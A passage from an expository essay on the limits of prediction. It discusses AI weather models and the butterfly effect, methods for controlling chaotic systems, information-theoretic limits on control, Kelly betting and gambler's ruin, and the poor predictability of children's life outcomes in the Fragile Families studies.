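Only the training data differed, so the experiment is good evidence that coarse data cause all three effects, at least in this simple system. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions or their fast-growing errors. Leaving out detail can therefore improve the network's forecasts, even though finer detail usually helps a physics-based model.

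The team found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, respectively. Forecasts made by running the 24-hour network repeatedly were useful for 9.3 days. Those made with the one-hour network were useful for only 2.0 days, and their small errors grew faster and spread to larger scales, somewhat as they do in physics-based models.

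This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz's equations. The one-hour network makes 24 predictions for each one the 24-hour network makes, so its own mistakes have many more chances to build up. It also produced more small-scale variation than the reanalysis contains, which suggests that some of the error growth was artificial. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the network reproduced the real butterfly effect.

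Chen and colleagues examined in September 2026 whether probabilistic AI models do any better. These models are designed to produce many possible forecasts, so the spread among those forecasts ought to be more realistic. The team compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS with ECMWF's physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four AI models, uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales over time, but the team concluded that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

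The evidence for that conclusion is strongest for NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's system, and the spread did not grow as expected. The other three began with about as much spread as that scale allows, so their spread had little room to grow rapidly. All the forecasts began on a single date in June 2021 and lasted five days, so the test provides little evidence about a limit of two weeks or more.

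### Which experiment would decide

Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere's large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least 30 days, because they found starting states from which forecasts followed the real weather for that long. They suggest that errors in small motions may affect large ones only weakly, and that AI models' lack of a butterfly effect may not be a fault. Zhang and colleagues instead infer from physics-based models that small errors spread to larger scales and limit forecasts to about two weeks.

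Hassanzadeh and colleagues take a middle position. They warn that AI models were trained on data that lack the small motions responsible for the fastest error growth, so slow growth in GraphCast is weak evidence of slow growth in the atmosphere. But they note that the standard view relies heavily on physics-based simulations with known faults, and that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with those simulations.

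The two sides' estimates for the first tenfold improvement in the starting state are closer than their headline figures. If errors double daily, as in GraphCast, the horizon formula for ordinary chaos gives 3.3 extra days, and Zhang and colleagues found three to five. The two sides disagree more about a second tenfold improvement, which would add another 3.3 days at GraphCast's growth rate but perhaps only hours under the strict butterfly effect.

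Vonich and Hakim suggest running their fitted states in a physics-based model. If forecasts from those states stayed accurate for much longer than two weeks in a model that includes small motions, that would be strong evidence for their view. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fitted states might still contain corrections that suit only GraphCast.

A test with simulated weather could avoid this problem. Researchers could run a detailed physics-based model twice, from states with the same large-scale weather but slightly different small motions, until the two simulations differed completely. They could then search for GraphCast starting states that reproduce each simulation for 30 days. If they found one for both simulations, GraphCast could fit the later weather even when the large-scale starting state did not determine it, and Vonich and Hakim's result would not show that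 the real atmosphere is predictable. If even the best GraphCast forecasts stopped matching soon after the simulations separated, Vonich and Hakim's success with real weather would be much more convincing.

For forecasters, the decisive test is to find a better starting state using only observations made before the forecast begins, then compare the forecast with the weather that follows. Even if there is always a starting state that would produce an accurate forecast, a more intelligent forecaster can benefit from it only if those observations are enough to identify it.

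## Steering or avoiding what cannot be predicted

Weather forecasters can only observe the weather, but people can often influence or avoid other chaotic systems, so a good outcome may not depend on a long-range forecast. This is the main reply to Heninger and Johnson's argument that chaos makes plans fail because it prevents detailed prediction.

### Four ways to do without a long forecast

A planner can avoid the chaotic region. Skilled pinball players try to keep the ball away from the disks, where its path soon becomes unpredictable. They catch it on a flipper, which stops it and removes the errors from the previous shot, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. Commenters on LessWrong point out that experts can keep this up until they are exhausted. Heninger, who also describes the strategy, finds the resulting game boring and suspects that designers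 make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

If the ball has to stay among the disks, frequent corrections can keep its errors small. Suppose a magnet under the table returned the ball to within 0.1 millimetres of its planned path after every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the magnet would then reduce it again, however long the game lasted. Fusion reactors use the same principle. Their fast magnetic controls confine a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

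A barrier can make detailed prediction unnecessary. In pinball, a plate across the gap between the flippers would keep every ball in play, whatever path it took, though the rules forbid it. A sea wall works the same way. Its engineers need to know how high the water is likely to rise, which they can estimate from long-run statistics, but they don't need to know which storm will raise it or when.

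Finally, some plans work tolerably well in every likely case. Suppose a garden party is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor party is worth 7 either way. If the chance of rain is 50%, the garden party is worth 5 on average, so a host without a forecast should choose indoors. A host with a perfect forecast would use the garden on dry days and the house on wet ones, for an average of 8.5. The forecast adds only 1.5 because the indoor plan already protects the host from rain.

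### Holding a system on an unstable orbit

Correcting a chaotic system can take very little force. If errors double at every step, the effects of a deliberate nudge do too, so a nudge of 0.001 grows to a change of about 1 after ten steps.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, turned this sensitivity into a method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. They are unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, but it keeps passing close to them. The method works as follows:

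1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of its short periodic orbits.
2. Choose the orbit on which the system performs best.
3. Measure how fast small deviations from that orbit grow, and how far the orbit moves when one adjustable setting changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system happens to pass close to the orbit.
5. Change the setting by just enough to cancel the growing part of the deviation by the next pass, and repeat as needed.

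Nobody has to know the system's equations, because recordings of a single variable can supply all these measurements.

The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows how the last step works. Each value x, between 0 and 1, determines the next one:

next x = r × x × (1 − x).

When the setting r is 3.9, the values jump about chaotically. The simplest periodic orbit is the single value 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, which the formula turns into itself. A small deviation e from this value becomes −1.9e at the next step. Raising r by a small amount d adds about 0.19d to the next value, so the new deviation is

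−1.9e + 0.19d,

which is zero if d = 10e. If x is 0.001 too high, raising r from 3.90 to 3.91 for one step brings it back to within 0.000003 of the orbit. Without the nudge, the deviation would almost double.

If the controller can change r by at most 0.01, the method works only when x comes within about 0.001 of the orbit. A smaller limit therefore means a longer wait. Ott and colleagues tested this on a two-variable system called the Hénon map, where their formula implies that halving the limit makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. According to lecture notes from Caltech, someone who knows the system well can shorten the wait by steering it towards the orbit.

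Random noise does no lasting damage if it is small enough. An occasional larger shock can knock the system off its orbit, and it then moves chaotically until it comes close enough to the orbit for the controller to stabilize it again. The method fails if such shocks are frequent.

Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be "a great advantage" for a controller. Small nudges can put a chaotic system on any of many different orbits, and the controller can switch between them as needs change, whereas the same nudges only slightly change the orbit of a system that is already stable. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two orbits at will.

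### Keeping Lorenz's model in one wing

A controller may only need to keep a system away from unwanted states, which is less demanding than holding it to one orbit. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) gives an example using Lorenz's three-variable model, with settings that make the chaos die out and leave a steady rotation. To prevent this, the controller keeps the system in a "safe set" of states, chosen so that after any expected disturbance, a permitted correction can return the system to the set. The corrections could be smaller than the disturbances, since corrections of at most 0.055 were enough to withstand disturbances of up to 0.080.

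In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used the more familiar version of the model, in which the state circles one of two "wings" and switches to the other at irregular intervals. They aimed to keep the state in one wing. One run of the model stood in for the real weather, and the controller had only measurements of that run, taken every eight time steps with a typical error of 1.41. One circuit of a wing takes about 75 steps.

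After each measurement, the controller updated its estimate of the current state and made three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared that forecast with one that stayed. It used the difference between the two to set the direction of a small nudge at each of the next seven steps. A run succeeded if the simulated weather stayed in one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 circuits.

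Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy*, list the success rates, each based on 40 runs.

| Size of each nudge | Forecast of 2 circuits | 2.5 circuits | 3 circuits | 4 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 2.5% | 55% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 25% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 17.5% | 20% | 52.5% |

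With forecasts four circuits long, nudges of 0.03 succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Each nudge was about 2% of the typical measurement error and less than a tenth of the 0.32 error in the controller's estimate of the state. Nudges in random directions did not work. Very large nudges also did worse, partly because false alarms, harmless with small nudges, became harmful with large ones.

A controller can steer with nudges smaller than its own uncertainty because the nudges can accumulate. In ordinary chaos, a nudge and an initial error grow at about the same rate, so the error would hide a single nudge much smaller than itself. However, seven nudges of 0.03 in roughly the same direction add up to 0.21, and the controller can continue after the next measurement. Miyoshi and Sun found that this accumulation mattered. When they left out the small nudges that had failed to prevent a switch by themselves,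 the success rate fell.

A controller with a shorter forecast can compensate with larger nudges and better planning. Nagai and colleagues used a program that calculated how each possible nudge would affect the forecast, then adjusted the whole sequence of nudges by gradient descent to keep the state in the chosen wing. With forecasts of a quarter of a circuit, this succeeded in all 40 runs when nudges could be as large as 0.4, but failed every time when they were limited to 0.05.

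A more careful version of the program plans one step ahead, then two, and so on up to the full forecast. At a quarter of a circuit, with nudges of up to 0.2, it raised the success rate from 0% to 82.5%. The measurements and permitted nudges were the same, so the gain came entirely from better planning, but the calculation took 42 times as long.

### From model weather to real weather

*Control Simulation Experiments of Extreme Events with the Lorenz-96 Model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2022) used a model with 40 variables, which represent weather at 40 sites around a circle of latitude. Errors in the model double in about two days, as in some full weather models. The paper defined an extreme event as a value above 14.217, which occurs about twice a year without control. In various settings, well-chosen nudges prevented nearly all of these events over 100 simulated years, while random nudges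 prevented none.

That method normally nudges all 40 sites, which would be hard in a real atmosphere. When restricted to one site at a time, it prevented only about 60% of extremes in one test. Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, raised this to 94% with a form of robust planning. If any of ten week-long forecasts contains an extreme event, their program tests an intervention at each of the 40 sites in all ten forecasts. It then chooses the site with the mildest worst-case outcome across the ten forecasts, and re-evaluates the choice every day. At a 94% success rate, an extreme event occurs about once in nine years instead of twice a year. Intervening at two sites at once raised the success rate to 99.4%.

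For the 94% result, the program took a fifth off the constant forcing that drives the weather at the chosen site, so these interventions were not tiny. The controllers in both studies also had a perfect model, because their forecasts used the same equations as the simulated weather. Real forecasters have neither a perfect model nor a practical way to push on a whole region of the atmosphere.

Real attempts to modify the weather have a poor record. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project STORMFURY seeded tropical cyclones with silver iodide to weaken them. The first results looked promising, but later studies questioned them. Cloud seeding can increase rainfall, but only where the air is already supersaturated with water vapour. Miyoshi and Sun hope to find interventions small enough for engineers to carry out, such as one that moves extreme rain away from a vulnerable area. They warn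 that any real use would need agreement on its social, ethical and legal consequences, because a change that helps one place could harm another.

Researchers have begun to use more realistic simulations. Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025) compared ways of searching for effective interventions in simulated atmospheres, including a simulation based on real conditions. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, worked best, especially when there were many quantities to adjust. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) adds seasons and random noise to a simple model, so the controller has to work under changing conditions. None of this work has yet shown that anyone can steer a real storm.

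### How much information control requires

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that applies however clever the controller is. They measure a system's disorder by its entropy, the uncertainty about which state it is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a system in a known state has none. The theorem states that

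entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable blind + information gathered.

A blind controller acts without observing the system. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about the system lets it remove at most one bit of disorder beyond what a blind controller could remove.

Suppose a lamp in a closed room is equally likely to be on or off, a button outside toggles it, and the aim is to leave it off. Someone who can't see the lamp achieves nothing by pressing the button, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. Looking first provides one bit of information, and pressing the button only if the lamp is on then removes the whole bit of uncertainty about its final state.

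If a sensor reports the lamp's state correctly 90% of the time, someone who trusts it will end up with the lamp off 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so feedback has removed 0.53 bits, which is exactly the amount of information the sensor provides. Greater intelligence could not remove more with the same sensor and button.

An off switch that works from any starting state would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, distinguish actions like pressing the button, which keep starting states distinct, from actions that lead many starting states to the same result. Barriers work in the second way, so a controller that can build them can succeed with little information.

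Chaos keeps adding disorder, so the controller needs a continual supply of information. When every available nudge leaves the system chaotic, that information must arrive at least as fast as uncertainty grows. If errors grow fivefold at each bounce of the pinball, keeping the ball near its path takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. Over 100 bounces, this adds up to the same number of bits as the extra precision needed to predict them all in advance. The controller can collect those bits with ordinary instruments during the game, whereas a forecaster needs them all at the start, from a measurement about 10⁷⁰ times finer.

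These are minimum rates, and Touchette and Lloyd found that the method of Ott and colleagues needs a higher one. Larger systems also require more information. To control the entire state of the 40-variable weather model, a controller would need information about all 13 independent directions in which errors grow. Preventing extremes is easier because the controller can let most of the state vary.

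According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), information-based limits hold for any controller that doesn't use information from the future, including one that learns. More intelligence can still help a controller extract more information from its measurements or find an action that needs less information. The theorem limits how much disorder the controller removes, not how much good this does, so an operator could still save a city using a single bit of information about when to close a floodgate.

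### Whether control answers the argument from chaos

The LessWrong essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made good plans impossible, people could not plan either. Yet people have found plenty of regularities to exploit, and the essay argues that there is no reason to think they have already found almost all of them.

This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes greater intelligence useless. Heninger and Johnson claim less than that, since they accept that many tasks leave ample room for improvement. The essay also gives no evidence of how much regularity remains. That has to be measured separately in each domain, and it may differ greatly between weather forecasts within ten days and those a month ahead.

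The essay's second point is that people can control some systems they can't predict. Its example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. It normally swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration can force it upright without any forecast or measurement. This shows that control doesn't always require prediction, but the method depends on having a pendulum small enough to shake. Nobody can do the same to the atmosphere, and greater intelligence alone would not provide the machinery.

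The pendulum shows that an agent can sometimes control a system beyond its ability to predict it, which one commenter in another LessWrong discussion of chaos had argued was impossible. Prediction can still matter for control. In the experiments with Lorenz's model, the same small nudges worked with a forecast of four circuits but failed with one of two, which contradicts another commenter's claim that the difficulties of prediction and control are unrelated.

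A further objection is that control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller stays in contact with it. This is true of the nudging methods, but not of a barrier that stays up by itself. Another commenter noted that a much less intelligent rival could cancel a controller's nudges if it had faster feedback. The experiments with Lorenz's models didn't test this, because none of them included an opponent.

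## How noise and missing information cap an edge

The information a controller gathers limits how much disorder it can remove. A similar limit applies to anyone who makes predictions or places bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and each toss is independent of the others. Someone who calls heads with probability g is right with probability

0.7 × g + 0.3 × (1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and nothing else helps predict a toss, the best anyone can do is call heads every time and be right 70% of the time. Someone who calls heads on 70% of tosses, to match the coin, is right only 58% of the time.

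Forecasters often state a probability instead of making a yes-or-no call. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so lower scores are better. Someone who always states a probability s for heads will score on average

0.7 × (1 − s)² + 0.3 × s² = 0.21 + (s − 0.7)².

Better reasoning can remove the second term, which is zero when s is 0.7. The 0.21 is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor given the available information. A predictor who has to learn the coin's bias from N earlier tosses, and states the share of heads so far, has an error that is higher by 0.21/N on average. After 100 tosses the difference is only 0.0021, so even a perfect reasoner could hardly do better than this predictor.

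### Why the limit depends on the information

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe a program that must sort points into two groups. With one measurement of each point, the groups overlap, and no method can tell them apart there. A second measurement separates them completely. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), training can't bring a classifier's error below a certain minimum, but better data collection can lower that minimum.

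A coin toss is slightly predictable to someone who knows which side started up. In 2007, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicted that a tossed coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time, because it wobbles and so spends more time in the air with that side up. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350,757 tosses by 48 people. The coins landed heads 50.0% of the time but landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time. After allowing for differences between people, the paper estimated that someone who saw the starting side could win $19 on average from 1,000 one-dollar bets. Without that information, a bettor could expect only to break even, however intelligent they were. The bias also shrank as people practised, perhaps because they learned to toss with less wobble, so the largest possible edge depends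 on who is tossing.

Roulette is a larger example. A European wheel has 37 pockets and a winning single-number bet returns 36 times the stake, so a random bet loses 2.7% on average. But casinos traditionally accept bets while the ball is already moving. On a level wheel, the ball always leaves the outer rim at the same speed, and a gambler who times its laps can calculate

time until it leaves = (present speed − leaving speed) / deceleration.

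The speeds of the ball and the wheel give a rough idea of where the ball will drop. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, timed both by hand and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would give a return of 18%. This is weak evidence, because luck alone would give about 11 correct predictions. They then used a camera above the wheel for 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than expected by chance, but it bounced so unpredictably that most other pockets showed no clear pattern. They concluded that the profit margin was slim and that a casino could remove it with minor adjustments.

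The mathematician Henri Poincaré used a wheel simpler than a roulette wheel to illustrate chance, and assumed that nobody could measure its starting speed precisely enough to predict the result. Roulette gamblers got around this by measuring the ball's motion after the launch. Their advantage came partly from better timing equipment and partly from working out how to use information that everyone at the table could see.

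*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that claims about irreducible error are "entirely conditional on information sets", and that nobody can know when a prediction has reached its ceiling. This is convincing if the ceiling covers everything that anyone might someday measure, but researchers can sometimes work out the ceiling for a fixed set of measurements. If many cases have identical records and 70% of them turn out one way, no predictor using only those records can be right about more than 70% of those cases. Detailed records are rarely identical, so this method works best when the records contain little information.

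Some researchers use "irreducible" more loosely, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents. They apply it to the error of the best model of a chosen type. By that definition, the error of the best straight line through curved data is irreducible, even though fitting a curve would reduce it. Such error does not cap what greater intelligence can achieve, because a better reasoner would choose a better type of model.

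### How fast a small edge can make money grow

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) calculated how much a gambler can gain from imperfect information. He imagined a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still offering even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time and double his money, but if it is sometimes wrong, this strategy eventually ruins him.

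Suppose the wire is right with probability q, and the gambler always bets a fraction f of their money. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. In the long run, the number of doublings per bet, measured in bits, is

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f).

This is highest when f = 2q − 1, which gives

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

With q at 55%, the gambler should bet 10% of their money each time. The money then grows at 0.0072 bits per bet and doubles in about 138 bets.

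| Chance of winning | Best fraction to bet | Growth in bits per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | 3,470 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

For small edges, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. A 55% chance of winning gives five times the edge of a 51% chance, so the money grows about 25 times as fast. Each extra percentage point of accuracy therefore adds more growth than the one before. The growth rate stops rising when irreducible error prevents further gains in accuracy, which can happen long before the gambler reaches one bit per bet.

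The maximum growth rate equals the amount of information the wire provides about each result. At 90% accuracy, this is 0.53 bits, the same as for the lamp sensor with the same accuracy.

Betting more than the best fraction of one's wealth reduces growth. At a 55% chance of winning an even-money bet, someone who bets 20% of their wealth each time gets almost no long-run growth. Someone who bets everything each time multiplies their average wealth by 1.1 per bet, but has only a 0.25% chance of having any money left after ten bets. A few very lucky winners raise the average.

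Kelly's result assumes that gamblers can reinvest their winnings and choose how much to bet. His figure of 0.0072 bits also assumes that the bookmaker's odds are fair to someone without the wire. If a bookmaker offers even odds on the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, anyone who knows about the bias can grow their money at a rate of 0.12 bits per bet without a private wire, so other people's mistakes can be worth as much as secret information. But if the bookmaker pays a profit of only 95 cents on each dollar bet on a winner, a bet with a 51% chance of winning loses money on average, and it is best not to bet.

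### How repeated rounds turn a small edge into victory

Small edges can also add up in a contest that ends when one player has everything. Suppose two players share N units, and the loser of each round pays the winner one unit. One player starts with i units and wins each round with probability p. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, finds the chance Pᵢ that this player wins everything by looking one round ahead:

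Pᵢ = p × Pᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p) × Pᵢ₋₁.

Rearranging this shows that each additional unit raises the chance of winning by r = (1 − p)/p times as much as the unit before. Adding up these increases, and using the fact that a player with all N units has already won, gives

Pᵢ = (1 − rⁱ)/(1 − rᴺ).

If p is exactly one half, the chance is i/N, so a player who holds 10 of the 100 units wins everything 10% of the time. This rises to 34% with a 51% chance of winning each round, and to 87% with a 55% chance. A small advantage in each round can thus outweigh a rival's ninefold advantage in resources, though the contest lasts about 1,180 rounds on average at 51% and 770 at 55%.

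Stake size matters as much as the edge. The formulas in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* give these chances of turning 10 units into 100.

| Stake per round | 49% chance per round | 51% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.9% | 34% | 87% |
| 2 units | 3.5% | 21% | 63% |
| 5 units | 6.8% | 14% | 34% |
| Everything, or as much as the target requires | 9.3% | 11% | 14% |

A player with an edge should make the smallest possible bets. With stakes of a tenth of a unit, a player with only a 51% chance of winning each round wins everything 98% of the time, but this takes about 44,000 rounds. A player at a disadvantage should bet as much as possible, because a longer contest favours the player with the edge. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes a version in which both players choose their stakes. In equilibrium, the disadvantaged player bets boldly and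 the favoured player bets timidly.

These results depend on the rounds being independent, because more rounds can't average out an error that affects all of them. Suppose a player's theory of the game is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the player's chance of winning each round is 60% if it is right and 50% if it is wrong. The average chance is still 55%. Starting with 10 of the 100 units and betting one unit per round, the player wins everything 98% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. That averages 54%, compared with 87% if each round had an independent 55% chance.

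A player also has to survive the early rounds. With a 51% chance of winning each round, a player who holds 50 of the 100 units will win them all 88% of the time, but most players who start with 10 go broke before they reach 50. A rival can also keep the edge from accumulating by ending the contest early, learning from its losses or refusing to keep playing.

A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has only that chance in a single all-or-nothing round. If both players instead start with 50 units and bet one unit per round until one runs out, the same player is almost certain to win. Long matches in backgammon and poker favour the better player for the same reason. A weaker party therefore has good reason to force a single decisive contest, which a stronger party has good reason to avoid.

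### When to stop thinking and start measuring

When more thought can't improve a prediction, more information still might. The value of information is

average result when deciding after the measurement − average result of the best decision without it.

In the garden party example, a perfect weather forecast was worth 1.5 before subtracting the cost of getting it.

Suppose someone can bet 100 units at even odds on one toss of a biased coin. They know that one side comes up 70% of the time, but each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Without more information, they gain nothing on average, and more thought can't change that. If they first watch one test toss and bet on the side that came up, they win 58% of the time and gain 16 units on average. If they knew the favoured side, they would gain 40 units on average.

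Information has value only if it could change the decision. In this example, a second test toss by itself is worth nothing. If it matches the first, the bettor makes the same bet. If it doesn't, neither side looks better, so keeping the original bet is as good as switching. A third toss can break the tie, which raises the average gain to 22.7 units. Five tosses raise it to 27.0 and seven to 29.9. If each test costs 2 units and the bettor has to choose the number in advance, five is best.

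It makes sense to start measuring when another hour of thought would improve the decision less than spending the same time and money on measurement. Thinking may still be worthwhile then, because it can identify a better measurement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a learning program can sometimes postpone a decision or choose which data to collect next, so it helps to know whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or randomness.

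Small and Tse retell a popular story about an English mechanic called Jagger, who reportedly went to Monte Carlo in 1873 with six assistants, who recorded the results of six roulette wheels for five weeks. Each wheel had its own slight bias, and he won steadily for a week until the casino moved the wheels between tables. He could have reasoned that an imperfect wheel might favour some numbers, but he needed the records to know which ones.

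### How experiments limit the gains from faster thought

As in poker, halving an edge quadruples the number of measurements needed to detect it, and measurements take time. It takes about 400 tosses to show that a coin is biased if it lands heads 55% of the time, and about 10,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time.

Good reasoning can sometimes reduce the amount of data needed. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery based their estimate of the same-side bias on only 27 coin tosses, because high-speed film let them measure the wobble and a physical model predicted its effect. But testing the prediction still required a large experiment. An earlier set of 40,000 tosses by two people had given ambiguous results. Bartoš and colleagues report a rate of about 1,000 tosses an hour, so their experiment took roughly 350 hours of tossing. Sharing the work among many people shortened the wait, but that gain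 came from added resources rather than greater intelligence.

If a project alternates between thinking and experiments, and thinking becomes k times as fast, then

new duration = thinking time / k + experiment time.

Suppose each cycle takes one week of thinking and three weeks of experiments. Even instant thinking would only shorten the cycle from four weeks to three, making the project a third faster.

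This calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same, but a more intelligent planner could redesign them. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 parts is faulty, and a reliable week-long test can show whether any chosen group contains it. Testing parts one by one could take almost 20 years. Testing half of the remaining parts each week finds the fault in ten weeks. A better plan is to number the parts in binary, with ten digits each, and test ten overlapping groups at once, one for each digit. Each group contains every part with a 1 in that digit. After one week, the ten results give the ten digits of the faulty part's number.

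Identifying one part among 1,024 takes ten bits of information, and each yes-or-no test provides at most one, so planning can't reduce the number of tests below ten. Better planning saves almost 20 years, but it can't shorten the last week without a faster test.

In medicine, the delay can be much longer. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, a drug trial can't go faster than the biology it has to observe. If a drug is meant to prevent a disease from returning for five years, the direct test takes at least five years. A clever researcher might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, which could make later trials much shorter. But confirming that the sign predicts the outcome also takes five years, unless old records or stored samples already contain the answer.

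## Predicting and persuading people

Anyone who knows a coin's bias can calculate the irreducible error in predicting its flips, but nobody can do this for a teenager's school grades. Researchers can only try many ways of predicting such outcomes and see where accuracy levels off.

### Children's lives from birth to fifteen

The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a study that had followed over 4,000 American families from a child's birth around 2000 (*Predictability of Complex Systems*, 2025). 160 teams received data on the children up to age nine and predicted six outcomes at age 15. To predict school grades, for example, they had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and the later grades of 2,121 children to learn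 from.

The organisers scored the predictions by the share of variance they explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best score for grades was 0.19. Since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, the typical error of the best predictions was only 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average grade for every child. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict, and a linear formula with four variables an expert chose did almost as well as the winners.

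Salganik and colleagues also found that prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so different methods failed on the same children. This suggests that the methods had reached a common limit. But all the teams learned from the same few thousand families, so the limit could come from the sample size as well as from the unpredictability of the lives themselves.

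Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these two possibilities:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. Learning error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true average for people with that record. Suppose three children have identical records and later get grades of 2, 3 and 4. The best prediction for all of them is 3, which leaves an average squared error of 0.67. Someone who predicts 2.5 has an error of 0.92, and better reasoning could remove only the 0.25 that is learning error.

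To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best algorithm predicted. Charles, for example, had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term those grades covered, he worked in the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working there. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Both events happened after the data ended at age nine, so no analysis of those data could have revealed them.

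Other errors came from gaps in the survey. Lola's grades were better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. The survey had no questions about neighbours. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. At age nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which covered both distant relationships and ones with physical fights.

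People can usually find a reason for a surprising result afterwards, so the interviews are more useful for identifying possible causes than for measuring how much each one matters. The interviews did not reveal any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Adding thousands of questions to a survey reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error unless the number of families grows too. Even if an expert could narrow the survey to 1,000 useful answers, and only pairs of answers interacted, a program would have to estimate 1,000 separate effects and 499,500 interactions from about 2,000 children. A far more intelligent forecaster might know in advance which few combinations matter, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about people's lives. The score of 0.19 therefore shows that the methods of the time had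 saturated on these data, but it doesn't establish the highest score possible.

### A wider test of the same families

Predictions were also poor for a much larger set of outcomes than the original six. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds …*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

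A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Even for these outcomes, complicated models added little. Compared with a formula that used only the single most informative answer, the winning models had a median gain in R² of 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth.

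For height, the simple formula matched the winning model only after the researchers added a second variable. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, while the winning model, the best of thousands with access to more than 15,000 variables, reached 0.62. Adding the child's height relative to others at age nine raised the simple formula's R² to 0.62 as well.

Outcomes that combine several answers, such as a scale of material hardship, were somewhat easier to predict than single answers (median R² of 0.06 versus 0.02). Combining answers cancels out some of the noise in each one.

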